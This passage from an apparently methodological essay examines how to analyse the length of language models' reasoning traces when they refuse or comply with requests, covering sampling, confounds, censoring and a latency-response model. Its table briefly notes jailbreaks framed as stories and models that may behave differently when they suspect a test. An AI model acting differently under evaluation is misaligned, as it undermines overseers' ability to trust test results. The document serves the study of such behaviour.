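Distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one's traces, weakens the link between length and difficulty. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study, led by Hu, in which the trace length of models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation of 0.64 with the time people took on the same problems. In the small models that imitated them, the correlation was 0.34. Squaring these correlations shows that the variation that trace length and human time share falls from roughly 41% to 12%.

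Hu and Wang take this as a sign that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and that imitation copies only its appearance. The drop could also be due to model size, since a small model may find different problems hard than people do. Its traces could then match its own difficulties closely but human times badly. Either way, the drop matters for research on safety decisions, because much of that research uses R1-Distill models, which are cheap to run and have readable traces. Before using length as a sign of difficulty in any model, a researcher should test whether the two are related in that model, using requests of known difficulty.

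### An analysis that avoids the worst errors

A sound analysis starts with many attempts at each prompt. Comparing refusals with compliances on the same prompt requires at least one of each, and rare decisions take many attempts to observe. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, five attempts have a 23% chance of including a compliance, and 32 attempts have an 81% chance. Prompts that always get the same decision drop out of the comparison, so the result applies only to prompts on which the model's decision varies.

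The set should include both harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, every error is a compliance and every compliance is an error, so no amount of data can separate the effect of complying from the effect of being wrong. Let δ be the extra length that comes with complying, for instance because of drafting, and ε the extra length that comes with a wrong decision. Then

on harmful prompts, compliances minus refusals = δ + ε

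on harmless prompts, compliances minus refusals = δ − ε

In the worked example, the raw differences are 958 and 42 tokens. Solving the two equations gives δ = 500 and ε = 458, so the estimate for drafting is now correct, but errors still appear to take 458 extra tokens. Within each kind of prompt, both differences are 500, which gives δ = 500 and ε = 0. Only solving the equations and comparing within each kind of prompt together show that the model did not reason any longer before its errors. The method assumes that drafts are equally long for harmful and harmless requests, so the requests in the two sets should be for similar things.

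Trace lengths are heavily skewed, so a few very long traces can dominate an average. If 99 traces have 300 tokens and one loops until it reaches 30,000, the mean is 597. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 314. Hu and Wang use logarithms partly for this reason and partly because lengths are more naturally compared by ratio than by difference. Drafting is an exception. A 500-token draft multiplies the length of a 200-token trace by 3.5 but that of a 900-token trace by only 1.6, so on a log scale drafting seems to have a much larger effect on clear-cut prompts, where traces are shorter. It is better to remove the draft before taking logarithms.

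Two kinds of trace need separate treatment. A trace of zero tokens has no logarithm, so the analysis should first model whether the model reasoned at all and then how long the trace was when it did. A truncated trace should stay in the data as one whose length is at least the limit. Statisticians call this censoring. If the model expects log lengths with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a trace cut off at c tokens contributes the probability of exceeding the limit,

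1 − Φ((log c − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its decision stays unknown unless the researcher runs the prompt again with more room, which is the better solution where money allows.

A joint model can then use decisions and lengths together. The Latency-Response Theory model of Xu and colleagues is the most developed candidate. For model i and problem j, with R = 1 for a right answer and T for the length of the trace, it consists of

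P(Rᵢⱼ = 1) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log Tᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + noise with variance λⱼ

(θᵢ, τᵢ) ~ bivariate normal, with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ.

In the first line, θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's easiness, and a is how sharply the problem separates able models from weak ones. As before, ω is a problem's baseline length and τ is a model's "speed". For a problem with a = 1, b = 0.5, ω = 6.5 and φ = 0.4, an average model (θ = τ = 0) is right 69% of the time and typically writes 665 tokens. A model one standard deviation abler is right 93% of the time, and a model one standard deviation slower writes 992 tokens. (Here λ is a variance and has nothing to do with the length penalty.)

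Applied to safety, R would be 1 for a correct refusal or a correct compliance. However, Xu and colleagues assume that accuracy and length are independent once ability, speed and the problem are fixed. That is reasonable for ranking models, and they mention ways to relax it, but it means that ρ only compares models with one another. A strongly negative ρ would show that models with longer traces make better safety decisions, but not whether any one model decides better when it writes more.

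The extra terms from the worked example would fill that gap. For attempt k by model i on prompt j,

log Tᵢⱼₖ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + δCᵢⱼₖ + εEᵢⱼₖ + noise,

where C is 1 if the model complied and E is 1 if the decision was wrong. On a log scale, δ and ε are proportional differences, so ε = 0.1 would mean traces about 11% longer before errors. Ideally each prompt would also have its own baseline for each model, since models differ in what they find hard. Xu and colleagues proved that researchers can recover the ability and speed parameters of their original model from data. Nobody has done so for this extended version, so anyone who uses it should first try it on simulated data with known answers.

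Some of the necessary tests can be run only on open models or by the companies themselves. Finding the commitment point requires the raw trace, which Anthropic withholds, and its models from Claude 4.6 on also reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the answer. Several leading models can't be tested without reasoning, including Claude Fable 5.2, where developers cannot turn thinking off, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects the effort setting "none". Outsiders can still send the same prompt many times and record the decision and the token count. This is enough for the comparison within prompts, but the token count will still include the draft.

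### Tempting inferences and how to test them

| Tempting inference | What defeats it | Test that would rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance follows long traces, so the model talked itself into it. | Ambiguous prompts draw both long traces and compliance, and the trace may contain a draft. | Compare attempts at the same prompt, counting only the tokens before the draft. |
| A short trace before a refusal shows a reflex. | The preference for refusing may simply be strong, or the request may come late in a conversation. | Resample the prompt in a fresh conversation, and find the commitment point. |
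| Errors have longer traces, so overthinking causes errors. | Hard prompts are slow and error-prone, and the original GRPO favors long wrong answers. | Change the reasoning budget at random on the same prompts, and check that the length changed. |
| A long trace shows careful weighing. | Much of it may be repetition or checking after the decision. | Label the steps, compress the text, and find the commitment point. |
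| The jailbreak made the model think harder about the request. | A long story gives the model more to write about. | Put a harmless request inside the same story. |
| Long traces make refusal more likely. | A model that suspects a test may write more and also refuse more. | Randomly vary whether the prompt looks like a test. |
| One model deliberates more than another. | They differ in tokenizers, length rewards and distillation. | Compare each model with itself, and check that its length follows difficulty. |
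| The model reasons longer in one language than in another. | The same text can take more tokens in one language. | Measure how many tokens translations of the same trace take, and adjust for the ratio. |
| The model rarely complies when a limit keeps its reasoning short. | The researcher discarded the truncated responses, which were mostly compliances. | Keep them as censored data, and run those prompts again with a higher limit. |
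| A count of zero means the model did not reason. | The provider may have failed to report the count. | Look for reasoning text or a thinking block in the response, and treat a missing count as missing. |
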